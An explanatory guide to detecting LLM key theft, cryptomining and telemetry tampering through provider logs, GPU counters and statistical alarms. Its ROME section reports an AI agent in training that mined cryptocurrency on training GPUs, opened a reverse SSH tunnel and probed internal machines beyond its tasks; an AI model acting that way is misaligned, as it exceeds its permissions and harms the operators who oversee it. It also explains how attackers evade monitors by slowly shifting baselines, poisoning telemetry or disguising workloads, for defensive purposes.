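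A gateway has no record of calls that a thief makes directly to the provider with a stolen provider key. If every application holds a copy of that key, a leak from any of them lets the thief bypass the gateway. Some gateways instead store the provider's key themselves and issue their own keys to applications. A thief who steals one of those has to go through the gateway, which can count the calls and block them.

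A company that uses hosted models and has time for only one data source should probably start with the provider's log. The log includes calls made directly to the provider with a stolen key, and reading it requires no changes to existing software. It is less useful for explaining what happened, because one key may serve thousands of customers and the log doesn't show which tool result made a prompt longer. The application has to record which customer and which tool result were involved.

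Employees also use LLMs through coding assistants, which telemetry from a company's own applications doesn't cover. VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can all export telemetry, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. Users have to turn the export on in VS Code Copilot, so a company can't assume that every laptop is sending data.

For a self-hosted model, the server can measure the time to first token and the time per output token without including network delay. GPU counters also cover work that never passes through the model server.

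### Charging each call to an identity

A total is much more useful when each call can be traced to its source. The record should include the key, the service that made the call, the user it was for, and the agent and its version. The version helps separate faults from attacks, because a jump that begins with version 3.3 on every account is more likely to be a bug than a theft. The record should identify the key by a label, such as "support-prod", and never contain the key itself, because anyone who can read the logs could then use it to spend the company's money.

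Shared keys make it difficult to tell which program is responsible for usage. If a support assistant, a report writer and a nightly job all use one key, the provider's log combines their usage into a single number. An odd pattern, such as calls at 3 a.m., is then easy to attribute to the nightly job, which runs at that hour. A shared key also makes the response more disruptive, since disabling it stops all three programs. The simplest fix is to use one key per service and environment, so that a developer's test key is separate from the one that serves customers.

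Even separate keys don't identify the user behind a call. The application or gateway has to add a user ID, which it should take from the user's login. If the gateway accepts whatever ID the caller supplies, an attacker can attribute calls to someone else or spread them across a thousand invented users, each below the alarm threshold. When an agent works for a user, the record needs both the agent's ID and the user's, so that an investigator can check whether the agent is misbehaving for everyone or only for one user.

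### Sampling and retention

Storing every trace of a busy system can be expensive, so many companies keep only a sample. They usually decide whether to keep a trace when it starts. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model and server as fields that should be available at that point. The token counts don't exist yet, so this method can't select the expensive sessions to keep.

If a company keeps 1% of traces at random and an attacker runs 50 expensive sessions, the chance that it keeps none of them is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%. Sampled traces are therefore a poor basis for alarms, and token and request totals should count every call before any sampling. The company can also wait until it knows the outcome before deciding which traces to keep. It can then keep all traces with errors, many tool calls or high token use, plus a small random share of the rest for comparison.

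How long to keep the data depends on how late an attack or fault might be discovered. The METR theft lasted three weeks, so a company that deletes records after 14 days would have lost the first week of a similar attack, including any sign of how it began. Keeping individual call records for 90 days and hourly totals for a year is a reasonable starting point. At roughly one kilobyte per record, 90 days of records for a million calls a day would take up about 90 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

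### Whether to store prompts

Prompts are much bigger. Requests in Nixon and colleagues' data average about 5,800 input tokens. At that length, and roughly four characters per token, a million prompts a day would fill about two terabytes in 90 days. In agent sessions, much of this text is repeated from earlier calls.

Privacy is the larger concern, because customers type names, addresses and medical details into chat boxes, and retrieval adds the company's own documents. By default, OpenTelemetry records no prompts or outputs. Developers who want to record them can put the text on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing environments, or store it elsewhere with separate access controls and leave only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or produce a lot of telemetry. With separate storage,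 the upload is meant to run whether or not the trace is sampled, so a company that keeps 1% of its traces could still be storing all of its prompts.

Telemetry can leak secrets even when it leaves out prompts. Kröhling (2026), in *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data*, describes a bank that started a program with a password in its launch command. OpenTelemetry's software copied the whole command into every span, and the password reached the bank's monitoring vendor. An API key in a launch command could leak the same way, so a system meant to detect stolen keys might expose one.

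Resource alarms depend on counts, so they work without any prompt text, but the text helps people find out later why a session grew. One compromise is to keep all prompts for a few days in a separate store that few people can open, then retain only those from sessions that raised an alarm. Another is to store a fingerprint of each prompt, a short code calculated from the text, which reveals repeated prompts without storing the words. An ordinary fingerprint changes completely if an attacker adds one random character, so detecting near-copies requires a type designed to give similar codes for similar texts.

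### False and missing telemetry

An attacker who can write to the telemetry can mislead the people and systems that rely on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that chooses Python libraries based on how often they have worked before. An attacker sends false reports that a secure library keeps failing and that a malicious one succeeds. The agent then starts recommending the malicious library to other users, even though nobody has changed the model or its prompt.

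Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the events that the client sent with those that arrived at the analysis system. They also suggest checking whether a single key or customer produced most of the reports, such as 90% of the failures recorded for one tool, and reviewing changes to the rules in case someone has redefined an error code as a success.

The same trick could hide a theft. An attacker who controls the shop's application could make it report 2,000 tokens for a call that used 200,000. Comparing events sent with events received wouldn't reveal this, because the number was already false when the application sent it. The company needs a second count that the attacker can't alter, which for hosted models is usually the provider's.

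To reconcile the two sources, a program can total the calls and tokens for each key and hour in both and raise an alarm when the gap is larger than normal. Both sources must use the same time zone and the same definition of input tokens, and the program should wait until the provider's data is complete. If both sources list individual calls, the program can match them by response ID and list the calls that appear in only one.

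If the provider's count is higher than the company's, the cause may be a copied key, an unlogged program or lost company records. Timed-out requests can also make it higher, because the provider may charge for an answer the application never received. If the company's count is higher, the likely causes are duplicate records, late provider data or false entries. Most applications copy their token counts from the provider's replies, so comparing the counts is a good way to find missing or altered records but would not reveal a mistake in the provider's meter.

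Records also go missing by accident. Every service can stay up while a transfer between them silently drops events. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A small test call, sent every few minutes under its own key, helps to distinguish these cases. If its record doesn't arrive, the logging has probably failed, and only the provider's count can be trusted until someone repairs the logging.

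## Reading GPU telemetry on hardware you run

An organisation that runs a model on its own GPUs has no provider's log to compare with its records, but it can measure the chips. Every program that calculates on a GPU uses power and memory, even if it never sends a request to the model. The main check compares the GPUs' work with the tokens that the model server produces and the jobs that someone scheduled. If they don't match, an intruder may be using the hardware around the clock to mine cryptocurrency. The cause may also be harmless, such as an overnight job that nobody mentioned to the security team.

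### What the counters report

NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in AI data centres, provides a command-line tool called `nvidia-smi` that can print readings for each GPU every second. Other programs can fetch the same readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML).

| Reading | What it measures | Main catch |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which at least one piece of code was running on the GPU | A tiny program can push it to 100% |
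| Memory utilisation | Share of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory | It is not the amount of memory in use |
| Memory used | Amount of memory that programs hold | Many model servers reserve most of the memory at startup, so it barely changes with load |
| Power | Electricity use of the card, in watts | It can stay high while a loaded program waits |
| Temperature | Heat of the chip | It takes a minute or two to catch up with the load |
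| Clocks | Speed of the processors and memory | They can stay fast when there is no work |
| PCIe traffic | Data moving between the GPU and the rest of the machine | Each reading covers a fiftieth of a second |
| Processes | ID, name and memory use of each program on the GPU | An intruder can choose an innocent name |

Utilisation is a poor measure of how much work a GPU is doing. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of a sample period, between a sixth of a second and one second long, in which at least one kernel (a piece of code that runs on the GPU) was executing. A data-centre GPU typically has more than a hundred processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), but a reply in *GPU utilization*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that a single thread on one SM can produce a reading of 100%. A server answering one customer can therefore show the same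 utilisation as a server answering fifty. If a miner started running on a GPU already at 100%, the reading would not change.

NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes more informative counters, available through its Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). One of them, SM activity, is the fraction of time each streaming multiprocessor (SM) is busy, averaged over all the SMs. A reading of 20% can mean that a fifth of the SMs were busy all the time or that all of them were busy a fifth of the time. The counter still overstates work, because an SM counts as busy while its code waits for data from memory. NVIDIA describes a reading of 80% or more as "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective use of the GPU, and advises comparing several counters with the application's throughput.

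How often a monitor takes readings also matters. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, NVML measures PCIe traffic over 20 milliseconds, so a program that reads it once a second covers only 2% of the time and could easily miss a short transfer. DCGM reports averages over the whole interval between readings. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set of NVML counters that also run continuously and capture every spike in load, provided that samples are at least 100 milliseconds apart.

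DCGM's profiling counters require administrator rights. Developers sometimes have to pause the counters to use another profiling tool, which blanks the readings for every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors. An intruder with administrator rights could also pause them. A monitor should treat unexplained blanks as missing telemetry, never as zeros, and should send its readings to another machine as it collects them.

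### What to record from the model server

GPU counters don't include tokens, so the token counts for the comparison have to come from the model server, the software that loads the model and answers requests. *Production Metrics* lists what vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, can report. vLLM's counts of input and output tokens are running totals, so tokens per second is the difference between two readings divided by the seconds between them.

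vLLM also reports how many requests are running and how many are waiting. If the queue grows while customers send requests at the usual rate, the server has slowed down, perhaps because another program is taking up the GPU. Longer inputs and longer answers can have the same effect, so the queue needs to sit beside the token counts on a dashboard.

Another useful metric is occupancy of the KV cache, the GPU memory where the server keeps its calculations for the text of current requests. When this cache is full, the server may interrupt a request and redo part of the work later. vLLM counts these interruptions, called preemptions. The repeated work uses GPU time without giving customers more tokens, so a rise in preemptions can explain why GPU work is high relative to output.

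Cached input tokens take much less work to process than uncached ones. vLLM records cache hits and, separately, the number of input tokens it computed for each request. The number of computed tokens is a better measure of GPU work than prompt length.

### Comparing work with output

For a GPU that only serves a model, a simple estimate of its power use is:

expected power = waiting power + *k* × output tokens per second

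Waiting power is what the GPU draws when the model is loaded but no requests are arriving. The constant *k* is the extra energy per output token, in joules. The organisation can estimate it from measurements taken during its own quiet and busy hours. The estimate is rough because servers use less energy per token when they process many requests together, and because the formula doesn't account for changes in the mix of long and short inputs.

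A GPU can draw much more power while a loaded program waits for work than after the program ends. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. One NVIDIA L40S drew about 110 W while its program was loaded but inactive, and about 35 W after the program ended. In the cluster's long-running serving jobs, GPUs spent 61% of their time in this loaded but inactive state, which accounted for 48% of their energy. Power did not drop even when the team extended the wait to 2,048 seconds, about 34 minutes. An alarm for any L40S that draws more than 35 W without producing tokens would therefore give false alarms on most quiet nights.

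Suppose the shop from the first section moves its support assistant onto one L40S, which has a 350 W limit. (The numbers are invented, except for the waiting power and the limit.) At 2 p.m. the server produces 1,000 output tokens a second and the GPU draws 310 W. With a waiting power of 110 W, *k* is 200/1,000, or 0.2 joules per token. At 3 a.m. the server produces only 50 tokens a second, so the GPU should draw about 120 W. It draws 300 W, which leaves 180 W unexplained.

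The electricity bill would be no help. Over six hours, 180 W comes to 1.08 kilowatt-hours, or about 15 cents at the US average price that Lei and colleagues use. The other counters are more useful:

| Reading at 3 a.m. | Server waiting for customers | Scheduled job with long documents and short answers | Another program on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 120 W | 300 W | 300 W |
| SM activity | Low | High | High |
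| Input tokens computed per second | 200 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Processes on the GPU | Model server | Model server | Model server and one more |
| Job schedule | Nothing | Document job | Nothing |

The token formula fails for the second column of readings because nearly all the work goes into reading the input. Only the last column needs investigating. The extra program may be a developer's test, so the investigator should find out who started it before calling it an attack.

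A process list can also mislead. Akamai, a cloud and security company, analysed an attack on a decoy LLM server and found malware that was disguised as ordinary system activity and could install a cryptominer. The malware could run commands as the owner of the process for Ollama, another popular model server, so checking that every program belongs to the expected account would not have exposed it. A list of approved programs is a stronger check, especially if the monitor compares each file's fingerprint as well as its name.

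Tokens per second can also fall for different reasons. In the example, the queue is empty at 3 a.m. because customers are asleep. If a miner started at 2 p.m., customers would keep sending requests, so tokens per second would fall while the queue and the wait between tokens grew.

Changes to the system can also make the estimate inaccurate. Lei and colleagues concentrated requests on fewer GPUs in a pool of eight, leaving the rest lightly loaded at low clock speeds. Total energy fell to 56% of its previous level, while average utilisation hardly changed. After a change like this, a team has to measure its waiting power and *k* again.

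On a cluster that runs many kinds of work, operators compare GPU activity with scheduled jobs. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) matched the two for 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer. The GPU samples, taken every 10 seconds, had no job IDs, and the scheduler's records had no GPU readings, so the team assigned each sample to the job running on that machine at that time.

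Cankur and colleagues were studying performance, so they discarded samples that matched no job. They also left out jobs from staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs with average utilisation below 1%. A security monitor should keep all of this data. High power draw with no matching job is the clearest sign of unscheduled work, and an intruder could well use a staff account or run a series of short jobs.

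Matching by machine and time can also miss an unauthorised program. Perlmutter's scheduler gives a job all four GPUs on a machine even if the user asked for fewer. An unauthorised program on a spare GPU would appear to belong to the job unless the monitor also compares the number of busy GPUs with the number requested.

Comparing GPU work with token output would not detect someone who uses stolen credentials to prompt the model, because both would rise together. The organisation needs usage counts for each identity to detect this.

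### Recognising a workload from its counters

If GPU counters alone could identify what a program is doing, a monitor would depend less on process names and job records. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether they could in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, though their aim was to learn whether a regulator or cloud provider could tell that a customer was training a model without looking at the customer's code or data.

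They read nine NVML counters once a second, covering utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clocks and PCIe traffic. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference (using a finished model) and 185 were other work, including 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. From each 30-second window, they calculated 166 features, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate training from everything else.

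The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and had a false-positive rate of 3.06%. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so if that rate holds for each window, a GPU that never trains anything would produce about 88 false alarms a day. A monitor would therefore need to detect several suspicious windows before alerting anyone.

The classifier was also at least 99% accurate on each GPU model when trained only on the other eight. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre hardware. A company shouldn't expect thresholds from a developer's desktop to work on its servers.

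Disguised workloads were harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari built 20 families of them over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads missed one family completely. After further training, the classifier detected every disguise it had already seen. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari left each family out of the training data in turn, and it detected 92.2% on average. It did worst on training workloads disguised using knowledge of its inner workings, detecting 43% to 87% when the disguise was unfamiliar. It detected at least 99.6% of training workloads spread over several GPUs.

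A second source of data can help detect disguised workloads. On one desktop machine, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with the reading from a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer used about 70 to 80 W during ordinary machine-learning and scientific work, but 180 to 230 W under some disguises, because they kept the CPU busy. GPU counters cannot detect that CPU activity.

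These results apply only partly to a company guarding a model server. Rahman and Tajdari did not test servers with many simultaneous users, and they assumed nobody could tamper with the readings. The 98.2% figure is also for detecting training, and a training detector that works correctly would not flag a miner. A company looking for miners would have to train a classifier on its own serving workload and on real mining programs, then measure how well it separates them.

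### The L40S miner test

In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) propose a separate security chip that sits on top of an AI processor and monitors its sensors. To test the idea, they ran L40S GPUs under six conditions and read the counters ten times a second. They report that the readings distinguish all six conditions, including a "proxy miner" meant to mimic cryptocurrency mining.

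| Condition | Average power | GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 44.6 W | 0% |
| Simulated training | 348.9 W | 99.7% |
| Proxy miner | 87.2 W | 0% |
| Simulated data theft | 33.6 W | 0% |
| Simulated attack on memory chips | 237 W | 100% |
| Simulated inference | Below 90 W | 0% |

The proxy miner is a poor stand-in for real mining. Benda and colleagues describe it as the same matrix multiplication they used for training, under a different label. The same calculation should draw about the same power, but the miner drew only a quarter as much. Its utilisation stayed at 0% for five minutes, which by NVIDIA's definition means no code was running on the GPU. A real miner earns money only while it calculates, so its utilisation should be high.

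The fast clocks, raised power and zero utilisation that Benda and colleagues recorded most likely came from a program that was loaded but not working. The combination closely matches the harmless waiting state that Lei and colleagues found throughout their cluster. Benda and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign of mining and call it "uncharacteristic of any legitimate workload class." An alarm based on this pattern would flag idle model servers and probably miss an actual miner.

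The data-theft readings are also doubtful. The test program was supposed to copy one gigabyte out of the GPU repeatedly, which should produce traffic of gigabytes a second, but the recorded average was 603 kilobytes a second, less than in the simulated inference. Power was 33.6 W, close to the 35 W that Lei and colleagues measured on an L40S with no program loaded. The collector may have been reading a different GPU, or the copying may have stopped. Either way, the study gives no good evidence that these counters can detect mining or data theft.

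### The ROME case

In at least one documented case, an AI agent started real mining on AI hardware. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a mistake in the network settings, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs.

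The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system telemetry and its records of the agent's actions in training. The suspicious traffic always occurred during episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it. The agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training and opened a reverse SSH tunnel (a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer in), though neither was part of any task it had been given.

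The team added training data on safe behaviour. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also tightened restrictions on the model, and that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment.

GPU telemetry could have helped to measure the damage, and may have been part of the system data the team used. Per-process readings would show which GPUs the miner used and for how long, and therefore how much the lost training time was worth. If the miner ran as a separate program, comparing the process list with the job schedule might also have raised an alarm before the firewall did.

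Power alone would probably have been little help, because training already keeps GPUs busy. It would be better to compare power with training progress. Suppose a run on 100 GPUs normally completes 50 training steps an hour. If a miner took over ten GPUs, progress might fall to about 45 steps while power stayed the same. But agents in training often wait for tools to finish, and some tasks take much longer than others, so a 10% drop could easily look like normal variation. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's might correctly classify the cluster as training a model but miss the mining.

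The tunnel and the attempts to reach other machines would have used almost no GPU time, so the team needed the firewall to find them. Without the timestamped record of tool calls, the team might have kept looking for an outside attacker.

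## Setting baselines and alarm thresholds

Some readings are always suspicious, such as high GPU use when no job is running, but most can only be judged in context. Two million tokens an hour may be normal for an API key that serves customers and very strange for one that a developer uses for testing. A monitor therefore needs a baseline, which is the expected range of a metric for a given identity and time, and a threshold, which is how far a reading can go beyond that range before the monitor raises an alarm.

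### Why one fixed limit fails

Suppose the online shop's support assistant uses about 2 million tokens an hour on Tuesday mornings and 100,000 an hour at 3 a.m. If the shop sets an alarm at 5 million, a thief could add 4.8 million tokens an hour overnight, 48 times the normal use, without setting it off. If the shop lowers the limit to 1 million, the alarm will go off every working morning.

Many LLM services have a daily cycle. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud platform and found that load peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning. But *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace with customers around the world. A company should plot a few weeks of its own data before assuming that its load falls at night.

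Usage is also heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large values make up much of the total. In one workload that Xiang and colleagues studied, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A limit high enough for those 29 would be far too high to detect a thief using most other clients' keys, even at many times the normal rate.

Any fixed limit also goes out of date. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400 within a year, then fell back. *FineServe* notes that a new model release can quickly redirect traffic and change the typical length of requests.

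### Comparing like with like

The first improvement is to give each identity its own baseline. Xiang and colleagues found that over 48 hours, the largest clients were fairly stable in everything except how many requests they sent. The average request across the platform still changed, because clients with long inputs and clients with short inputs were busy at different hours. An alarm on the platform's average could therefore go off when every client was behaving as usual.

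Limits on single queries need a baseline too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) proposes an alert on any query that costs more than $0.05. In its example, this would catch an attacker's 1,000 expensive queries, but $0.05 is also the average cost, so the alert could flag a large share of the other 449,000. A per-query threshold has to be well above the normal range for that kind of query.

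Because coding agents use far more tokens than customer chats, an API key that serves both needs a separate baseline for each. The application itself should label each request by task, since an attacker who can choose the label will choose the one with the highest limit. If the groups are very narrow, such as one user, one task and one hour, each may contain only three readings, which is too few for a reliable baseline.

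Baselines should also account for the time of day. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* recommends scoring seasonal data within each season, because 75°F is an ordinary temperature over a whole year but very odd in January. For an LLM key, this means comparing usage at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday with usage at the same hour on the previous eight Tuesdays. Eight readings is a small sample, so a company can include the hours on either side or pool weekdays with similar usage. It should use the local time of the people who do the work, or the baseline will be an hour off whenever the clocks change.

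Planned changes, such as a heavy evaluation at METR, need to be on a calendar that the monitor can read. Before a software release, the shop can run the new version on a few hundred test sessions. If these use 1.4 times as many tokens as the old version did, the shop can multiply the old baseline by 1.4 until it has enough data from real sessions.

### Ratios that survive growth

Ratios change less than totals when the number of customers grows. Three are especially useful:

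- **Output tokens per input token.** The refund session used 700 output tokens and 8,350 input tokens, a ratio of 0.084. If an attacker pads the order record to 20,000 tokens, the session's input rises to 28,050 and the ratio falls to 0.025. Prompts that force long answers push the ratio the other way, so the alarm needs both an upper and a lower limit.
- **Tool calls per session.** The refund session made one. An average of four would be worth investigating.
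- **Cost per completed task.** If sessions cost 6.4 cents and 80% of them resolve the customer's problem, each resolved problem costs 8 cents. This number rises when sessions get more expensive and when more of them fail.

Ratios have their own daily cycles. In one of Xiang and colleagues' workloads, average input length rose by 13% between midnight and the afternoon while average output length fell by 18%, so the output-to-input ratio fell by about 27% on an ordinary day. Ratios also drift over longer periods. Over the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the median input stayed in the thousands.

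A ratio based on only a handful of sessions will fluctuate, so the monitor should wait for at least 50 or so sessions before using the ratio. It should also track totals, because someone using a stolen key for ordinary-looking chats may not change any ratio.

### Keys with no history

A new API key has no usage history from which to calculate a baseline. Until it has one, the monitor can use the baseline of similar keys or a forecast that the owner supplies when creating the key, such as "nightly reports, 3 million tokens, between 1 and 3 a.m." An alarm at three times the forecast is crude, but it works from the first hour. It also protects against a thief who has the key from the start, because the thief's use would otherwise be included in the baseline.

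Limits within a single session need no history either. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues compare each model call with the ones before it. Their middle setting stops a session in either of these cases:

- The input has grown by more than 10,000 tokens since the previous call.
- The input has grown by more than 2,000 tokens since the previous call, and that growth is more than three times the size of the session's first input.

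In the refund session, the second input is only 350 tokens longer than the first. With the padded order record, it would be 20,050 tokens longer, and the rule would stop the session before the shop paid for the second call. The rule wrongly triggered in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, both of which began with unusually short inputs.

A limit on the number of steps did much worse. At the same middle setting, it allowed five tool-using turns in a row and interrupted all 60 of the legitimate 8-to-12-step workflows that Zhang and colleagues tried. When they applied the limit only to sessions whose input was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none of the 60, but they had designed this change using the same workflows. A separate spending limit of $0.10 per session still stopped seven of them.

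Dollar limits like the $0.10 one don't transfer between models. The most expensive harmless session with a recorded price in the main tests cost $0.025, so that limit left plenty of room. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the refund question costs about $0.095 without caching, and one more model call would take it over the limit.

### Detector 1: a robust score for sudden jumps

Once a key has some history, the monitor can score how unusual each new reading is. One simple method is to subtract the average of past readings and divide by their standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically lie from the average, though one extreme past reading can distort both numbers.

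The robust score uses medians instead. The median is the middle value when the readings are in order. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the readings from that middle value. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, define the score as

score = 0.6745 × (reading − median) / MAD

and suggest treating anything beyond 3.5 as an outlier. The constant 0.6745 puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations when the data follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve).

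Suppose that on the last eight Tuesdays between 10 and 11 a.m., the support key used 1.5, 1.7, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3 and 12.0 million tokens. The 12.0 million came from a one-off test. The median is 2.0 million and the MAD is 0.3 million. If this Tuesday's reading is 4.0 million, the score is 0.6745 × 2.0 / 0.3, or about 4.5, and the monitor raises an alarm. Any reading above about 3.56 million would also trigger an alarm.

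The ordinary method, which uses the average and standard deviation, would not flag the new reading. The one-off test raises the average to 3.2 million and the standard deviation to 3.6 million, so the new reading scores only 0.2. The median stays useful until nearly half of the past readings are bad, so it would fail if a theft had already lasted five of the eight weeks.

The robust score has some practical problems:

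- **Few readings make it unreliable.** In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations, keeping the same 5% rate of false labels required a cut-off of 4.19 with 10 readings but only 3.60 with 40.
- **The MAD can be zero.** This happens on a key that is idle most nights, and the formula then divides by zero. The monitor needs a minimum MAD, such as 5% of the median or 10,000 tokens, whichever is larger.
- **Token counts are often lopsided, with a long tail of high readings.** Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that such data produce false outliers if the analyst assumes a normal distribution. Taking logarithms first usually helps, but it makes the detector less sensitive to rises. On the logarithmic scale, the 4.0 million reading scores only 3.1, and the alarm starts at about 4.4 million.

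A company can choose between the two scales by running both on a month or two of past readings and counting the alarms.

### Detector 2: a moving average, and how an attacker can shift it

A robust score judges each hour separately, so it can miss a modest increase that lasts all week. An exponentially weighted moving average combines the new reading with everything before it:

new average = *λ* × reading + (1 − *λ*) × old average

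The constant *λ* (lambda) sets how much the newest reading counts. When *λ* is 0.2, the average moves a fifth of the way towards each new reading.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an open textbook on quality control, describes an alarm that triggers when the average moves more than a set distance from a fixed baseline. For *λ* = 0.2, that distance settles at about 0.98 standard deviations. The support key's MAD of 0.3 million corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.44 million, so with a baseline of 2.0 million, its upper limit would be 2.44 million. One hour at 4.0 million raises the average from 2.0 to 2.4 million, just below the limit. A second such hour raises it to 2.72 million and triggers the alarm.

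Many monitors use a moving average as the baseline so that it adapts to growth, but this also lets an attacker shift the baseline. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists this among the known problems of anomaly detection, since an attacker may teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

For example, suppose a monitor updates its average once a day with *λ* = 0.2 and raises an alarm when a day's use is more than 50% above the average. A thief increases the key's total use by 5% a day. The average rises too, so each day's use settles at 25% above it and the alarm never goes off. After 30 days the key is using 4.3 times as many tokens as at the start, and after 60 days nearly 19 times.

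The fastest steady growth that avoids the alarm is

daily growth = *λ* × alarm margin

which is 0.2 × 50%, or 10% a day. A smaller *λ* leaves less room for the thief, but the monitor then takes longer to adjust to honest growth.

The monitor can close most of this gap by also comparing each day with the same weekday four weeks earlier and raising an alarm when use has doubled. This slower check will catch the 5% thief on day 15. A fast-growing product will also set it off, but a person can check that in a few minutes. The monitor should also exclude any reading that raised an alarm from the baseline until someone has explained it.

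### Detector 3: a cumulative sum for small, lasting rises

The upward cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the amounts by which readings exceed the baseline. For each reading, the monitor first calculates *y*, the number of standard deviations above the baseline for that hour. It then updates the sum *C*:

new *C* = the larger of 0 and (old *C* + *y* − *k*)

Subtracting the allowance *k* each time keeps small random rises from building up. When *C* passes a limit *h*, the monitor raises an alarm. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

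Suppose the support key uses 2.66 million tokens an hour, about 1.5 standard deviations above its baseline. Each hourly reading is well below the robust score's cut-off of 3.5, but it adds just under 1.0 to the sum, which passes 5 at the sixth reading.

Statisticians compare detectors by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. The figures below are from the textbook chapter and are for detectors that raise an alarm for both rises and falls. The first column also gives the equivalent for the support key.

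| Lasting change in use | One reading beyond 3 standard deviations | Moving average, *λ* = 0.2 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 readings | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations (0.22 million tokens an hour) | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation (0.44 million) | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations (0.89 million) | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations (1.33 million) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

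The simple limit detects large jumps slightly faster, but the other two methods are much better at catching small changes. Those two perform almost identically, so a company needs only one of them alongside the robust score.

A CUSUM that looks only for rises has half as many false alarms as one that looks for both rises and falls. The run-length tables in SAS Institute's software manual *XCHART Statement* (1999) give it an average of 930.89 readings between false alarms and 10.38 readings to catch a rise of one standard deviation. A company with 500 keys and one reading per key every hour has 12,000 readings a day, so it would get about 13 false alarms a day (12,000 / 930.89).

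Raising *h* to 6 reduces false alarms to about five a day but delays detection of a one-standard-deviation rise from 10.4 to 12.4 readings. With *k* = 1.5 and *h* = 2.3, the detector raises only about two false alarms a day and catches a rise of three standard deviations in 2.2 readings, slightly faster than with the usual settings. But it needs 54 readings to catch a rise of one standard deviation. This can be a good trade because thieves often use far more than the key's owner.

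All these figures assume that readings follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other. LLM usage breaks both assumptions. Extreme readings are more common than a normal distribution predicts, and Nixon and colleagues found that busy periods tend to persist, so one high hour makes another more likely. *Statistical Process Monitoring for Autocorrelated Data*, a paper by Zhang from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the independence assumption is often invalid in industry too. *Influence of the Sampling Interval, Decision Limit and Autocorrelation* (Box and Luceno, 1998) shows that the run length of a one-sided CUSUM depends on how strongly successive readings are related and how often they are taken. False alarms usually become more frequent when high readings cluster, so the true rate is probably higher than 13 a day.

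The baseline is also an estimate. In the textbook's simulations, the estimated standard deviation is too small about half the time, which makes the limits too tight. In one example with 100 past readings, the moving-average limit had to be 15% wider to give a 90% chance of reaching the intended run length.

Ordinary growth in use causes more false alarms. If every key's use rises by a quarter of a standard deviation (less than 6% for the support key), the average gap between alarms falls from 931 readings to 142. The 500 keys would then produce about 85 alarms a day. Someone therefore needs to review and update the CUSUM's baseline every few weeks.

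After an incident, it helps to start the sum at half the limit instead of zero. The chart then detects a rise of one standard deviation after an average of 6.35 readings instead of 10.4, but gives slightly more false alarms. A team that has just replaced a stolen key could do this to learn sooner if the thief still has access.

### Why most alarms are false

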